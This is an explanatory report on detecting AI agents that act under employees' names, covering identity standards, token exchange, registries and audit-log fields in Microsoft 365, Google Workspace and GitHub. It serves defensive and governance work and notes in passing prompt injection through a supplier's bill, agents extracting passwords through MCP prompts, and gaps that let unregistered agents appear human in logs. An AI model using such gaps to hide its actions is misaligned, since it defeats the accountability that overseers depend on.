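# Detecting Undisclosed AI Agents in Organizational Systems

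## How an AI agent comes to act under a person's name

An AI agent is software in which a language model repeatedly chooses actions and tools carry them out. Companies and their staff use agents to send email, change code, update support tickets and prepare payments. Many of these agents work through an employee's own account, so the email system or code repository records only the employee's name. An agent is undisclosed when nothing in the system marks its actions as an agent's. Detecting such agents means using logs, network traffic and traces on computers to work out which actions came from software and which from the person named.

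The problem grows out of "shadow IT", the software and hardware that employees use without the IT department's approval. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, argue that agents are harder to find than the chatbots that preceded them. Staff pasted text into chatbots in a browser, where a company could watch the web traffic. An agent often runs on the employee's laptop with the employee's permissions, and most of what it does there (editing files, running commands, opening encrypted connections) is also routine work for a developer. This makes it harder to hold the right person accountable, because an auditor who asks who changed a supplier's bank details gets the name of an employee who may have been away when the agent made the change.

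### Model, loop and tools

Suppose an employee wants to chase unpaid invoices. A chatbot drafts a reminder, which the employee copies into an email and sends. An agent is also given tools, such as mailbox search and a send function. The model outputs the name of a tool and its inputs, such as a search for invoices more than 30 days late. The surrounding program runs the search and returns the result to the model, which picks the next action. This repeats until the task is finished or the program reaches a limit. Anthropic's guide *Building effective agents* describes agents as models "using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop".

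A fixed script, whose programmer chose every step in advance, can send the same reminders. It doesn't become an agent if a language model polishes the wording. Anthropic calls a system with predefined steps a workflow, and reserves "agent" for systems in which the model directs the process. The two are hard to tell apart from outside, because both may connect to the same model provider and send the same emails.

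Definitions of an agent differ on borderline cases. Canale and Soulis define an agent as software that has access to a language model, runs a loop that turns the model's output into actions, and has tools that act on its surroundings. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describe systems that can decide and act with limited human supervision to achieve complex goals. Their project excludes models on their own and systems that only look up documents to improve an answer. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of 30 prominent products, used stricter criteria: at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions, the ability to change things on a computer, and enough versatility to handle more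 than one narrow job. The invoice chaser would fail the last condition. The broader definition is more useful for detection because an agent that does only one narrow job can still send a payment to the wrong place.

### Accounts, credentials and tokens

An account is a system's record of a user and what that user may do. A credential is whatever the user presents to show that the account is theirs, such as a password or a cryptographic key. After login, the system usually issues an access token, which lets its holder use a service within set limits and for a set time. Programs can also have accounts, called service accounts, and several programs may share one.

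Many access tokens are bearer tokens, which a service accepts from anyone who presents them. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post on identity for agents, warns that neither bearer tokens nor static API keys (fixed secret strings that programs use to call a service) prove identity. An agent that holds an employee's bearer token can therefore use it just as the employee would.

An agent can act for someone in one of two ways, delegation or impersonation, and the difference between them matters most for what a log can later show. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines both in an internet standard for swapping one token for another. OAuth is the standard many services use to issue tokens to programs. Suppose Dana, an accounts clerk, asks an agent to enter a bill in the finance system. Under delegation, the agent presents its own identity along with a statement that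 it is acting for Dana, so the finance system can log both names. Under impersonation, the agent presents a credential that identifies only Dana, and the agent is "indistinguishable from" her within the rights that credential grants.

"Impersonation" is a neutral term here for a design choice that the standard allows. An administrator can restrict an impersonating token to certain tasks, a short period or a single use. These limits narrow what the agent can do as Dana, but the log entry still reads "Dana". Most workplace impersonation is probably less carefully designed. According to NIST, it has "quickly become a common pattern" for people to give agents their personal and company credentials, and an agent that runs locally under a user's login can impersonate that user and reach most of what the user can reach.

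### Four routes to the wrong name

**An employee runs an agent in their own account.** Canale and Soulis consider this the most important case by volume. The employee installs a coding assistant or desktop agent to work faster, signs in as usual and lets it run, often without knowing that the company has a policy. The receiving system logs the employee's account. The laptop holds better evidence: the installed program, its running processes, its configuration files, the connection to a model provider, and the history that Windows keeps of executed programs. An agent that runs entirely in its maker's cloud leaves little of this evidence. A few employees also hide agents by renaming the program or running it inside a virtual machine (a simulated computer within the real one). Canale and Soulis did not design their detector to catch these employees because, they argue, a determined user with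 administrator rights can always evade software on a laptop.

**An employee can build an agent with a few dozen lines of Python.** The script has no product name, installer or publisher's signature, so it doesn't appear in an inventory of installed software. It runs in the same Python interpreter as harmless automation. According to Canale and Soulis, the remaining evidence comes from run time, network connections and configuration, such as a setting that redirects model requests to an unusual address. But the script may finish within seconds, between two scans of the machine, and it needs no outside connection to reach a model stored on the same laptop. The receiving system records the owner of whatever credential the employee put in the script.

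**A sanctioned agent can lose its label between systems.** A sanctioned agent, meaning one that the organization has approved and listed, may well start with its own identity but lose it when one system calls another. For example, an agent might file a refund request in the ticketing system under its own identity, on Dana's behalf. The ticketing system then exchanges the token it received for a new one that the finance system will accept. In the standard by Jones and colleagues, the field that identifies the acting party is optional, and the server that issues tokens determines whether the new one names both parties. If it names only Dana, the ticketing log shows an agent acting for Dana, while the finance log shows only Dana. An investigator with both logs can recover the agent's part by matching the entries, provided that something such as a common request number connects them, since the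 exchange itself creates no tight link between the old token and the new one. An investigator with only the finance log will blame Dana. When programs share a service account, the log shows that one of them acted, but not which one or for whom.

**An outside agent can act through an account holder's session.** A customer may tell a browser agent to log in to a shop and reorder supplies, or an intruder with a stolen token may point an agent at a company's systems. In both cases the log shows the account holder's name, and the organization has no access to the computer where the agent runs. It can examine only the network address, the text string the browser sends to identify itself, and the timing and pattern of the session, which often look ordinary. Of the 30 products that Staufer and colleagues indexed at the end of 2025, seven published stable browser strings and address ranges by which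 a website could recognize them. Six used strings like those of Google's Chrome browser and connected from home or local addresses. For 21, they found no documented practice of disclosing by default that an AI was acting. They worked from public documents and correspondence with developers and did not test how the agents behaved, so some of the 21 may disclose in practice. Amazon threatened legal action because Comet, Perplexity's browser agent, did not identify itself as an agent.

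### How often agents borrow identities, and how often staff hide AI use

Much of the evidence on borrowed identities comes from surveys that security vendors paid for. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports that 43% of organizations have agents on shared service accounts and 31% have them operating under human users' identities. The Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit that promotes good security practice, published the report and surveyed 228 IT and security professionals online in January 2026. Aembit, which sells identity and access management for agents, commissioned and financed the work and helped write the questionnaire.

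The survey asked how an AI agent's identity is "typically represented when it performs an action". Besides the 43% of respondents who chose a shared account and the 31% who chose a person's identity, 52% chose an application or workload identity (one that belongs to a running program), 36% chose a dedicated identity for the agent, and 12% were unsure. These answers add up to 174%, so respondents could evidently pick several. The 31% is the share of organizations that report the practice, and it doesn't measure the share of agents or actions that run under a person's name. The 43% and 31% can't be added together, because many organizations may do both. The same survey also asked how an agent's access is typically determined, and those answers add up to roughly 100%. Only 11% named a shared or generic account, while 23% named the permissions of the human making the request. That question concerns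 permissions rather than names in a log, but the answers suggest that shared accounts are the main arrangement in far fewer than 43% of organizations.

In the report, Baron found that 32% of organizations could "very clearly" distinguish agents' actions from humans', which leaves 68% that could not do so very clearly. The report's own summary and Cloud Security Alliance's press release, *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), both omit "very". The resulting stronger claim is hard to reconcile with another result, that 69% agreed at least somewhat that they could trace an agent's actions back to the context or the person that started them.

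Other surveys point the same way, though they measure slightly different things. A separate Cloud Security Alliance survey found unknown agents in 82% of enterprises. Another, commissioned by the identity company Strata, found that 84% of respondents doubted they could pass an audit of agents' behavior or access (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). Okta, which sells login software, reports in *AI Agents at Work 2026* that 68% of workers use AI agents, though workers describing their own use may well count a chatbot as an agent.

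The surveys on concealment are larger, but they cover AI tools in general. Briefly's *Researchers asked almost 50,000 people how they use AI* is based on a 2025 study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, which surveyed 48,340 people worldwide. Canale and Soulis cite its findings that 44% of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies and 61% had avoided revealing when they used it. EMARKETER's *AI at work* reports a lower figure from a 2025 survey by the software company Ivanti in six countries, in which 32% kept their AI use secret from their employer. The wording probably explains part of the gap, since a person who once failed to mention using a chatbot has "avoided revealing" it without keeping an ongoing secret.

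In June 2026 PagerDuty (2026), which sells software for managing IT incidents, published a survey of 1,250 office professionals at organizations with revenue of at least $500 million. Among those who had ever used AI for work, 66% had used tools they believed company policy did not allow. The share was 72% at firms with 1,500 or more employees and 60% at smaller ones. One form of concealment may be declining. Fortune's *Workers are lying less about AI* (2026) reports on a survey of 2,037 working US adults for the software company WalkMe. The share who admitted passing off AI work as their own fell from 48.7% in 2025 to 32.5% in 2026.

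Employees have reasons not to disclose their AI use. Among nondisclosers in the Ivanti survey, 36% liked having a "secret advantage" and 27% did not want others to question their abilities. Atlassian's *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring* gives that worry some support. In the software company's study, participants rated a hypothetical colleague on an email summarizing a business proposal. All of them saw the same email, but some also saw a note that AI had helped, and those participants rated the colleague lower. A rule that relies on staff declaring their agents therefore exposes those who comply to a penalty.

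### How to read a detector's test results

Suppose a system has logged 1,000 actions, 50 by agents and 950 by people. A detector flags 40 of the agents' actions and 95 of the people's.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Performed by agents | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Performed by people | 95 | 855 | 950 |

Recall, the share of agent actions that the detector flags, is 80% (40 of 50). Precision, the share of flagged actions that came from agents, is about 30% (40 of 135). The false positive rate, the share of human actions that the detector flags by mistake, is 10% (95 of 950). People easily confuse precision with the false positive rate. About seven in ten of this detector's flags are wrong, but an employee whose action it flagged might hear that it wrongly flags only one human action in ten. Precision also depends on how common agents are. Accuracy, the share of all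 1,000 actions that the detector sorts correctly, is 89.5%, but a detector that never flagged anything would score 95%.

Many detectors score each action, and an analyst sets a threshold above which actions are flagged. Lowering the threshold catches more agents but also flags more people. ROC AUC summarizes the scores without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen agent action scores higher than a randomly chosen human one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means that every agent action scores higher than every human one. If the detector in the example gave only two scores, flagged and not flagged, its ROC AUC would be 0.85 and its precision would still be 30%.

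## Giving sanctioned agents their own identity

An organization that wants to find hidden agents should first label the agents it already knows about. In the example above, agents performed 50 of the 1,000 logged actions. If sanctioned agents performed 40 of those 50 and signed in under their own names, the organization would only have to find the other 10 among the 960 actions still logged under a person's name.

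Each flag is then less likely to be correct, because agents account for a smaller share of the remaining actions. The same detector, with 80% recall and a 10% false positive rate, would flag 8 of the 10 remaining agent actions and 95 of the people's, so its precision would fall from about 30% to about 8%. But four-fifths of the agent actions no longer depend on a detector. Investigators also get a list of sanctioned agents, so if an agent program on a laptop matches no entry, they have a lead.

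Suppose Ana, in Acme's accounts department, wants an agent to read suppliers' bills in the finance system and list those due this week. Acme has to register the agent, give it a credential, grant it permission to read bills and be able to revoke that permission.

### Registering the agent and its owner

A registry is the organization's list of sanctioned agents. The entry for Ana's agent names it invoice-agent and records Ana as its owner. It might also list the agent's purpose, software, model, host machine and review date. Practice on what to record is unsettled. In their concept paper, Booth and colleagues asked industry which facts an agent's identity must include, whether those facts should stay fixed or change with each task, and whether to tie the identity to particular hardware or software.

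The owner's name matters because software can't be held responsible for what it does. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of standards and research, points out that an agent isn't a legal person and gets its identity from a person or organization that is. Ownership is harder to handle when a whole team uses one agent. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used login standard, finds that no popular protocol supports an agent shared by people with different permissions. Acme can still name Ana as the owner, but if Ben from procurement asks the agent about a bill, the agent's request to the finance system needs to identify Ben as the person asking.

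A name in a registry may also be ambiguous. If Ana and Ben each run a copy of the same program, "invoice-agent" identifies the software but neither copy. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes a discussion of this problem at a recent meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many internet standards. OAuth gives each program a client identifier, and people have often been imprecise about whether it stands for the software or for one running instance. Acme can avoid this confusion by keeping one entry for the software and issuing a separate credential to each copy.

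Booth and colleagues suggest handling the routine work with SCIM (System for Cross-domain Identity Management), an existing standard for creating, updating and removing accounts across many systems. Large organizations have trouble even listing their agents. In PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026), US official Doug Cossa acknowledges that the government has no unified system for establishing agents' identities across its agencies.

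### A credential for the running program

A registry entry doesn't stop another program from using the name invoice-agent, so the real agent needs a way to prove its identity. The simplest is a secret string that Ana pastes into its settings. NIST warns that people often leave such strings unprotected in configuration files and logs, where anyone who finds one can use it.

SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), an open specification for giving identities to running programs, removes the need for a pasted secret. SPIRE is software that implements SPIFFE. An administrator first records the facts that will prove a program's identity, such as the packaged image it started from and the system account it runs under. When the invoice agent starts, it requests an identity from a SPIRE component on the same machine, without presenting a password. SPIRE queries the operating system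 about the requesting process and compares the result with the administrator's record. If they match, it issues a signed document with a name such as acme/finance/invoice-agent. The document is short-lived, and SPIRE renews it for as long as the agent runs.

SPIFFE "authenticates the container and not the content", as Otsuka and colleagues put it, so an agent that follows instructions a supplier has hidden in a bill still holds a valid identity document. The method also suits a company server better than Ana's laptop, where a home-made Python agent runs under her account and in the same interpreter as her other scripts. The facts that SPIRE checks may be identical for all of them.

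An intruder might also steal a token after the agent has received it. Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), an extension of OAuth, makes a copied token useless on its own. The agent generates a pair of cryptographic keys and keeps the private one. The login server writes a fingerprint of the public key into the token. With each request, the agent sends a short statement, signed with the private key, that contains the operation, the address, the time and a hash of the token. The finance system checks the signature against the fingerprint. Someone who finds the token in a log file can't produce that signature without the private key.

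NIST says DPoP mitigates many kinds of token theft for both human and non-human users. A valid signature shows that the sender controls the right key, but not whether a person or an agent is acting, because people's software can use DPoP too.

### The token that lets the agent read bills

Ana still has to authorize the agent, which she does by signing in and approving access to her bills. Under the token exchange standard by Jones and colleagues, the agent can then send Acme's login server two tokens, one representing Ana and one representing itself, and request permission to read bills in the finance system. The server checks both tokens and applies Acme's rules on who may delegate what. Ana's token can include a field called `may_act`, which names a party allowed to act for her. If the request passes these checks, the server signs a single new token for the agent to present.

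The table compares that token with what the finance system would typically have if Ana had given the agent her password instead. The values are simplified; a real token stores the expiry as a count of seconds and the actor as a small nested record.

| Field | After token exchange | After login with Ana's password |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `iss` (issuer) | acme-login | acme-login |
| `sub` (subject) | ana | ana |
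| `act` (actor) | invoice-agent | absent |
| `aud` (audience) | finance-system | finance-system |
| `scope` (permissions) | bills:read | everything Ana may do |
| `exp` (expiry) | 15 minutes after issue | end of Ana's session |
| `cnf` (key confirmation) | fingerprint of the agent's key | usually absent |

After the exchange, the finance system can log both names if its log has room for them. It will also block the agent from paying a bill, whereas an agent with Ana's password could approve payments if that is part of her job.

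Acme may not need token exchange for simple cases. When someone connects a calendar app to an account, ordinary OAuth already issues the app a limited token and records which app received it. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro et al., 2025) argues that granting access to an agent needn't be very different, although an agent's autonomy calls for more care.

Much of that care goes into setting the agent's limits. Ana could write "only read, never pay" in the agent's instructions, but a model may fail to follow them, and the finance system receives no record of the restriction. South and colleagues use a medical example to show why a service needs information about an agent's limits. An agent that can process only text logs in to a telemedicine portal with a physician's ordinary credentials. The portal gives it the full patient record, including a specialist's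 video assessment, which the agent can't interpret. The agent produces a diagnosis without the video, and the physician overlooks the standard caveat that some information went unused. If the credential had described the agent's limitations, the portal could have asked a human to review the video.

Acme can set tighter limits than `bills:read` with Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension that could restrict the agent to a single supplier's bills. But with narrower permissions, the agent may have to ask Ana for approval each time it needs something new. South expects users to face thousands of authorization requests as agents multiply, and to approve them by reflex. NIST compares this to attacks that send login prompts to someone's phone until the person taps "allow". One remedy it mentions is a "flight plan", in which the user approves a planned set of actions.

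Agents can also use the same channel to ask for too much. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely adopted way to connect models to tools, lets an agent request more input from its user during a task. The protocol includes a warning against using this feature to request sensitive information. If Ana responds with her password, the agent can impersonate her after all.

### When one agent hands work to another

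Some of the bills are scans, so the invoice agent starts a second agent, scan-reader, to turn them into text. The token exchange standard allows a token to record this chain. Ana remains the subject, `act` names scan-reader, and a second `act` inside the first names invoice-agent. Under the standard, the finance system must base its decision on the token's main fields and the current actor, and treat earlier actors as information only.

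A nested list of names gives investigators a history but doesn't limit what anyone can do. Scan-reader needs only the scanned bills, so the server that issues its token should narrow the permission as well as add the name. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that OAuth handles a single delegation step well but that no deployed standard verifies a longer chain. One problem is that the last server signs the whole token, so the finance system has to trust that server's record of every earlier step. This is tolerable inside Acme, where the same login server handles each step, but much less so if scan-reader belongs to an outside firm with its own login server.

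South draws a similar boundary. Existing OAuth works well when an agent stays within one trust domain (a set of systems that rely on the same login authority) and its user is present. It may fall short when an agent crosses domains, runs long after the user has left, or enforces several users' permissions at once.

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes a system designed to make the narrowing tamper-proof. It uses macaroons, tokens to which any holder can add restrictions but from which no holder can remove them. Each macaroon carries a signature built from a chain of keyed hashes. The issuer starts with a secret key K and computes the first signature, s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier). Whoever adds a restriction computes the next one, sₙ₊₁ = HMAC(sₙ, restriction), and passes on only the new signature. The invoice agent can therefore add "bill 1042 only" before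 it hands the token to scan-reader. Scan-reader can't remove that restriction because it would need the previous signature, which it never received and can't feasibly compute from the new one. A finance system that knows K can verify the token by recomputing the chain. Macaroons don't by themselves name the agents that handled them, so an investigator would still want the actor field.

Longer chains also raise a privacy concern. Flanagan observes that a service can often verify an agent's authority without learning who granted it. If every service along the chain receives Ana's name anyway, the services could combine their records of what she was trying to do.

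### Withdrawing access

Ana changes jobs within Acme, and an administrator disables invoice-agent in the registry. If Acme has connected its systems properly, SPIRE stops renewing the agent's identity and the login server refuses new exchanges. But a finance system that checks tokens itself, without contacting the login server each time, will accept a token that was already issued until it expires. With the expiry in the table, the agent could keep reading bills for up to 15 minutes. If the agent had used Ana's password, Acme would have to change the password, which would disrupt Ana's work and might not close a session the agent already had open.

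Acme can also let an agent use a system without giving it the credentials. In MiniScope, one of the systems that Zhou and Zhang survey, an intermediary makes requests on the agent's behalf during a session and never exposes a reusable credential to the agent. To cut the agent off, the intermediary only has to stop forwarding its requests.

Revocation has to be more selective when people share an agent. If Ben also uses scan-reader, withdrawing Ana's grant shouldn't end his. VERA, also in Zhou and Zhang's survey, treats grants as links in a graph and removes them one at a time, so a shared agent keeps its access as long as at least one independent path of authorization still leads to it.

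Revoking an agent's access may also come too late to stop work in progress. Zhou and Zhang point out that a second agent can keep working after the first has changed its plan, that a stored copy can remain after permission to read the original has ended, and that a retry can repeat an operation whose outcome is unknown. So an administrator who disables the invoice agent should also look for queued emails and saved bills.

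### Proposals, drafts and products

The main proposals agree that an agent should be recognizable as an agent, but differ in what other information they attach to it. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes an identifier for each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, with information that others could look up before dealing with it. An investigator could also use the identifier to find out whom to contact after an incident. South and colleagues, including Chan, build on that work by adding the user. Under their "authenticated delegation," a third party can verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that this person has granted the necessary permissions. The second proposal is more useful for Ana's bills, because an identifier for the agent alone wouldn't show who authorized the agent to read them.

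South's paper for the OpenID Foundation recommends using existing standards for agents inside a company and says that agents should act with authority delegated by users instead of impersonating them. It also warns vendors against building incompatible identity systems. The paper cautions against relying on an MCP feature that lets any program register itself with a server and obtain credentials, because this makes registration easy but leaves the server with many anonymous clients. Acme's registry would be of little use if agents could register anonymously.

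Several IETF groups are working on separate parts of the problem. WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi System Environments) extends the identity of running programs across systems, and Transaction Tokens would carry authorization details through a chain of calls. A draft called AIMS combines existing standards into one architecture for agents. When Otsuka and colleagues reviewed it in April 2026, it was an individual submission and its security sections were still unwritten. The IETF meeting that Flanagan attended also included an exploratory session on tracing agents' delegations and interactions.

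| Scheme | Use for Ana's agent | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OAuth token exchange | Names Ana and the agent in one token | Published standard |
| DPoP | Ties the token to the agent's key | Published standard |
| SCIM | Creates and removes the agent's accounts | Published standard |
| SPIFFE and SPIRE | Identify the running program | Open specification and working software |
| WIMSE, Transaction Tokens | Carry identity and authority between systems | In development, according to NIST in August 2026 |
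| AIMS | Combines existing standards into one design | Individual draft in April 2026 |
| IDs for AI systems, authenticated delegation | Describe what an agent should disclose or prove | Research proposals |

Companies can already buy parts of this. HashiCorp's Vault, which stores and issues secrets, added native SPIFFE support in version 1.21, according to Otsuka and colleagues. *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* (Jadhav, 2026) describes Nvidia's Open Agent Safety Platform, which combines controls on running agents with optional hardware monitoring. Otsuka and colleagues found no product that covers an agent's whole life, from enrollment to accountability for its behavior, and the products that issue or check identities use incompatible credential formats.

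They go further and argue that agents need an identity system designed from first principles, because software is easy to copy and a credential can't guarantee what a model will do next. NIST and the OpenID Foundation prefer to extend existing standards. That is probably enough for detection inside one company, because an auditor who asks who opened a bill needs the actor's name, which today's standards can supply, and doesn't need a prediction of what the agent will do. The case for a new design is stronger when chains of agents cross company boundaries.

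### NIST's concept paper and its later warning

NIST has not yet published a standard or practice guide for agent identity. In February 2026 its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds worked examples from commercial products, released the concept paper by Booth and colleagues to ask whether it should demonstrate one. The paper asks how to bind an agent's identity to a human's, how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, and how to keep tamper-proof records that lead back to a person's approval. It concentrates on agents inside enterprises, where an organization has most control, and leaves external agents from untrusted sources for possible later work. (Signed web requests and signed payment mandates address some of those.)

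The concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the listing for a November conference talk. One response, *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026) by the digital identity software company SpruceID, argued that agents need their own identities, explicitly granted capabilities and centrally managed keys. NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (which uses "SI", for super intelligence, in place of "AI"), announces a summary of the comments and invites further feedback on a rolling basis.

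A different part of NIST ran a separate request for information on securing AI agents. Technology Policy Institute (2026) summarizes the responses to that second request. Okta, Cloudflare, Ericsson and others favored giving agents unique, verifiable credentials and narrow permissions, with revocation at machine speed. Several of these companies sell identity or security products, so they have a commercial interest in this approach. The institute found a consensus that NIST's existing digital identity guidelines are the right foundation but incomplete for agents. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy describes a point from the comments that is more relevant to detection: bot-detection tools can block automation but can't confirm that a person has properly delegated a task to it.

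In an August 2026 post that drew on responses to its concept paper, NIST warned that credential sharing is a bad idea in all contexts. Sharing undermines non-repudiation, the assurance that people can't later deny a transaction made in their name, which finance and health care depend on. NIST is nearly as critical of agents that run on a laptop under the user's local account, because they encourage people to keep secrets in local files and make a central registry hard to maintain. But it expects local agents to persist, and suggests running them in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits what they can reach.

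In September, NIST (2026) finalized guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. In October, it followed the August warning with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). According to Galluzzo, the demonstration project was still being planned in November.

### Agents that never enroll

All these schemes identify only the agents that someone enrolls. An employee who hides an agent won't enroll it, and neither will an intruder. Many organizations also don't enroll the agents they know about. According to figures cited by Otsuka and colleagues, 21.9% of organizations treat agents as independent identities, and 45.6% run them on shared API keys. The Cloud Security Alliance survey described earlier put the share with dedicated agent identities higher, at 36%.

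The usual reply is that an organization can make enrollment the easier path by blocking the alternatives. NIST says the "secure path" must also be the "easy path" if consumers are to stop sharing credentials, and the same applies to employees. A vendor commenting on the post adds that people share credentials because it is the fastest way to get an agent working, and that guidance alone won't change this.

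Suppose Acme acts on that advice. It gets rid of long-lived API keys for the finance system and requires DPoP for programs that connect to it. It replaces Ana's password with a passkey, a cryptographic credential stored on her laptop that she unlocks with a fingerprint. It also lets her register an agent in five minutes. An agent in someone else's cloud can no longer log in as Ana with a password, because she no longer has one. If Ana only wants an agent to read her bills, registering one is now the easiest way to do it.

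The reply fails for an agent on Ana's own laptop. The agent can wait until she has signed in and then work in her browser, so the finance system receives requests from her session and usual device. Neither the passkey nor DPoP shows whether Ana or the agent moved the pointer. South makes the broader point that agents bypass the authorization controls companies have built for programs when they operate a screen as a person would.

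Blocking shared credentials can also backfire if a company does it before registration is easy. An employee who faces a three-week approval process has a reason to move the agent to a personal computer, where Acme can see even less of it. Registration may also expose Ana to the penalty that Atlassian found for disclosing AI use. Advocates of this approach haven't shown how many more employees register their agents once a company blocks shared credentials, so the size of the effect is unknown. The approach should work best on people who borrowed a credential for convenience. Agents whose users have something to hide will still be unmarked in the log, as will every agent that works inside a session its user opened.

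## Keeping logs that show whether a person or an agent acted

A token that names both Ana and her agent helps an investigator only if the finance system copies both names into its log. Acme needs a provenance log, which records who or what performed an action, for whom, and by what authority.

### What an entry needs

Suppose Ana's agent opens bill 1042 in the finance system at 09:14. The table compares a useful log entry for that event with the entry that would typically exist if the agent had logged in with Ana's password.

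| Field | Agent with its own identity | Agent with Ana's password |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acting agent | invoice-agent, copy 2 | absent |
| Person represented | ana | ana, recorded as the actor |
| Authority used | token with fingerprint 7f3a, `bills:read` | Ana's login session |
| Tool called | `read_bill` | web browser |
| Object opened or changed | bill 1042 | bill 1042 |
| Time | 09:14:07 | 09:14:07 |
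| Task identifier | task-581 | absent |

Ana would have left the entry in the last column if she had opened the bill herself.

The authority field should hold a hash of the token, because anyone who can read the log could use a bearer token stored there in full. A hash is a short value computed from some data, and nobody can feasibly work backward from it to a well-made token. GitHub's audit log stores a SHA-256 hash of the token, along with the type of authentication and the token's permissions, according to its *Identifying audit log events performed by an access token*. If someone steals a token, an administrator can search for its hash to find every logged event that used it.

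*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), an individual draft submitted to the IETF, would also require every record to include the outcome. Outcomes are worth recording because they show when an action failed. Ana's agent is only allowed to read bills, so Acme would learn more from one failed attempt to pay a bill than from a hundred successful reads.

### Following one task through three systems

Suppose Ana also lets the agent read her mailbox and open tickets. A supplier emails to ask why Acme hasn't paid bill 1042. The agent reads the email, opens a ticket asking Ben whether the goods arrived and, once he confirms, looks up the bill in the ledger. If the agent sends "task-581" with each request and all three systems log it, a single search finds the records of the whole job. The IETF draft *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* proposes passing such context between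 systems so that their records connect a user's intent to the delegation, the authorization and the final action.

Without a shared task identifier, an investigator has to use whatever identifiers the logs have in common. In *Investigating suspicious AI workflows in Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, written for the security company Red Canary, Graeber works through an example from May 2026. Entra is Microsoft's login service, and Agent ID is its system for giving agents identities. In a staged scenario, an agent sent an email with the subject "Here is your invoice" on Graeber's behalf, and he then reconstructed the event from the logs.

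The mail server's record contained an agent identifier as well as Graeber's own address, so it showed that an agent had acted for him. But it didn't give the agent's name, and the network address it recorded belonged to Microsoft. The record also contained identifiers for the access token and the request. Graeber found both in an entry in the log of Microsoft Graph, the interface programs use to reach Microsoft 365, and that entry gave the true network address. He then used the token identifier to find a sign-in record with the agent's name, Agent001, and its permissions. Another log showed that he had consented to the agent about 20 minutes before it sent the email.

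Matching the records by time would have been less reliable, because the mail record dates the token to 15:21:45 and the sign-in record for the same token gives 15:26:45. Even the complete set of records had no field for the type of sign-in, so Graeber inferred that the agent was acting on his behalf because one field marked the program as an agent and another marked the account it acted for as `notAgentic`.

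That trail was unbroken because Microsoft ran every system on it and the agent had its own identity. Acme's mail server, ticket system and ledger may come from three companies. If programs share an API key for the ticket system, Acme can't tell from the key which program acted, just as it can't with a shared service account. Acme could have each program send its name with the key, but any program that holds the key could send any name.

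A connector, a program that links two systems, can also lose the agent's name. South describes gateways that exchange a detailed agent token for a plain API key because an older system requires one. MCP doesn't fully standardize how its servers log in to the services behind them, so developers often write their own method. Ordinary software already has this problem. Afi says its backup software must impersonate a Google Workspace user for everything it does there. When it backs up a company's directory, it acts as one of the company's top-level administrators.

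A local agent that runs under its user's login may leave nothing in the logs to distinguish it from the user. *The Agents Entra Can't See*, from the IT publication Petri, describes an employee who buys a small computer just for an agent and registers the computer as a company device. The agent then passes every login check, even if Microsoft ties the employee's tokens to that machine. Petri concludes that detection has to happen on the computer itself.

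### What Microsoft 365, Google Workspace and GitHub record

All three products now have log fields for agents, though not every entry has every field. The table matches these fields to the ones in Ana's entry. Its sources are Microsoft's documentation, the Microsoft records that Graeber published, Google's *Workspace Studio log events* and *Gmail log events*, and GitHub's *Audit log events for agents*.

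| Field | Microsoft 365 | Google Workspace | GitHub |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acting agent | `AgentId`, `AgentName`, `AgentVersion` | Agent ID, Agent name, By an agent | `actor_is_agent` |
| Person represented | `UserId` | Actor | `user` |
| Authority used | Token identifier, in mail records | OAuth client ID, in Gmail records | `hashed_token`, `token_scopes` |
| Tool called | `AISystemPlugin` | Step name, Step app | In a separate preview stream |
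| Object opened or changed | `AccessedResources` | Resources, in Gmail records | Depends on the event |
| Task identifier | Login session ID | Run ID | `agent_session_id` |

Each vendor's task identifiers are its own, so a GitHub session number won't help anyone search a Gmail log.

In Microsoft's Entra logs, the label most likely to mislead an investigator is `notAgentic`. Microsoft applies it to any standard user, application or service account. It means that the account isn't registered as an agent, so a home-made agent that signs in with an employee's account gets the label too. An administrator who sets the "Is Agent" filter to "No" and treats the results as human activity will count undisclosed agents as people. Programs that download the logs through Microsoft Graph can also miss agents that have their own user accounts, because Graph returns the label for those agents only if the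 request includes a special header.

Microsoft's record of a Copilot conversation identifies the user, the agent and the files that Copilot opened. It lists the messages by number and marks which were prompts, but the documented fields don't include their text. However, Microsoft's page on Agent 365 describes the audit log as capturing prompts and responses, which Microsoft can display in its data security tools. An investigator who needs the wording will probably have to use those tools. For AI applications from other companies, Microsoft creates these records only if the customer turns on pay-as-you-go billing, and it keeps them for 180 days.

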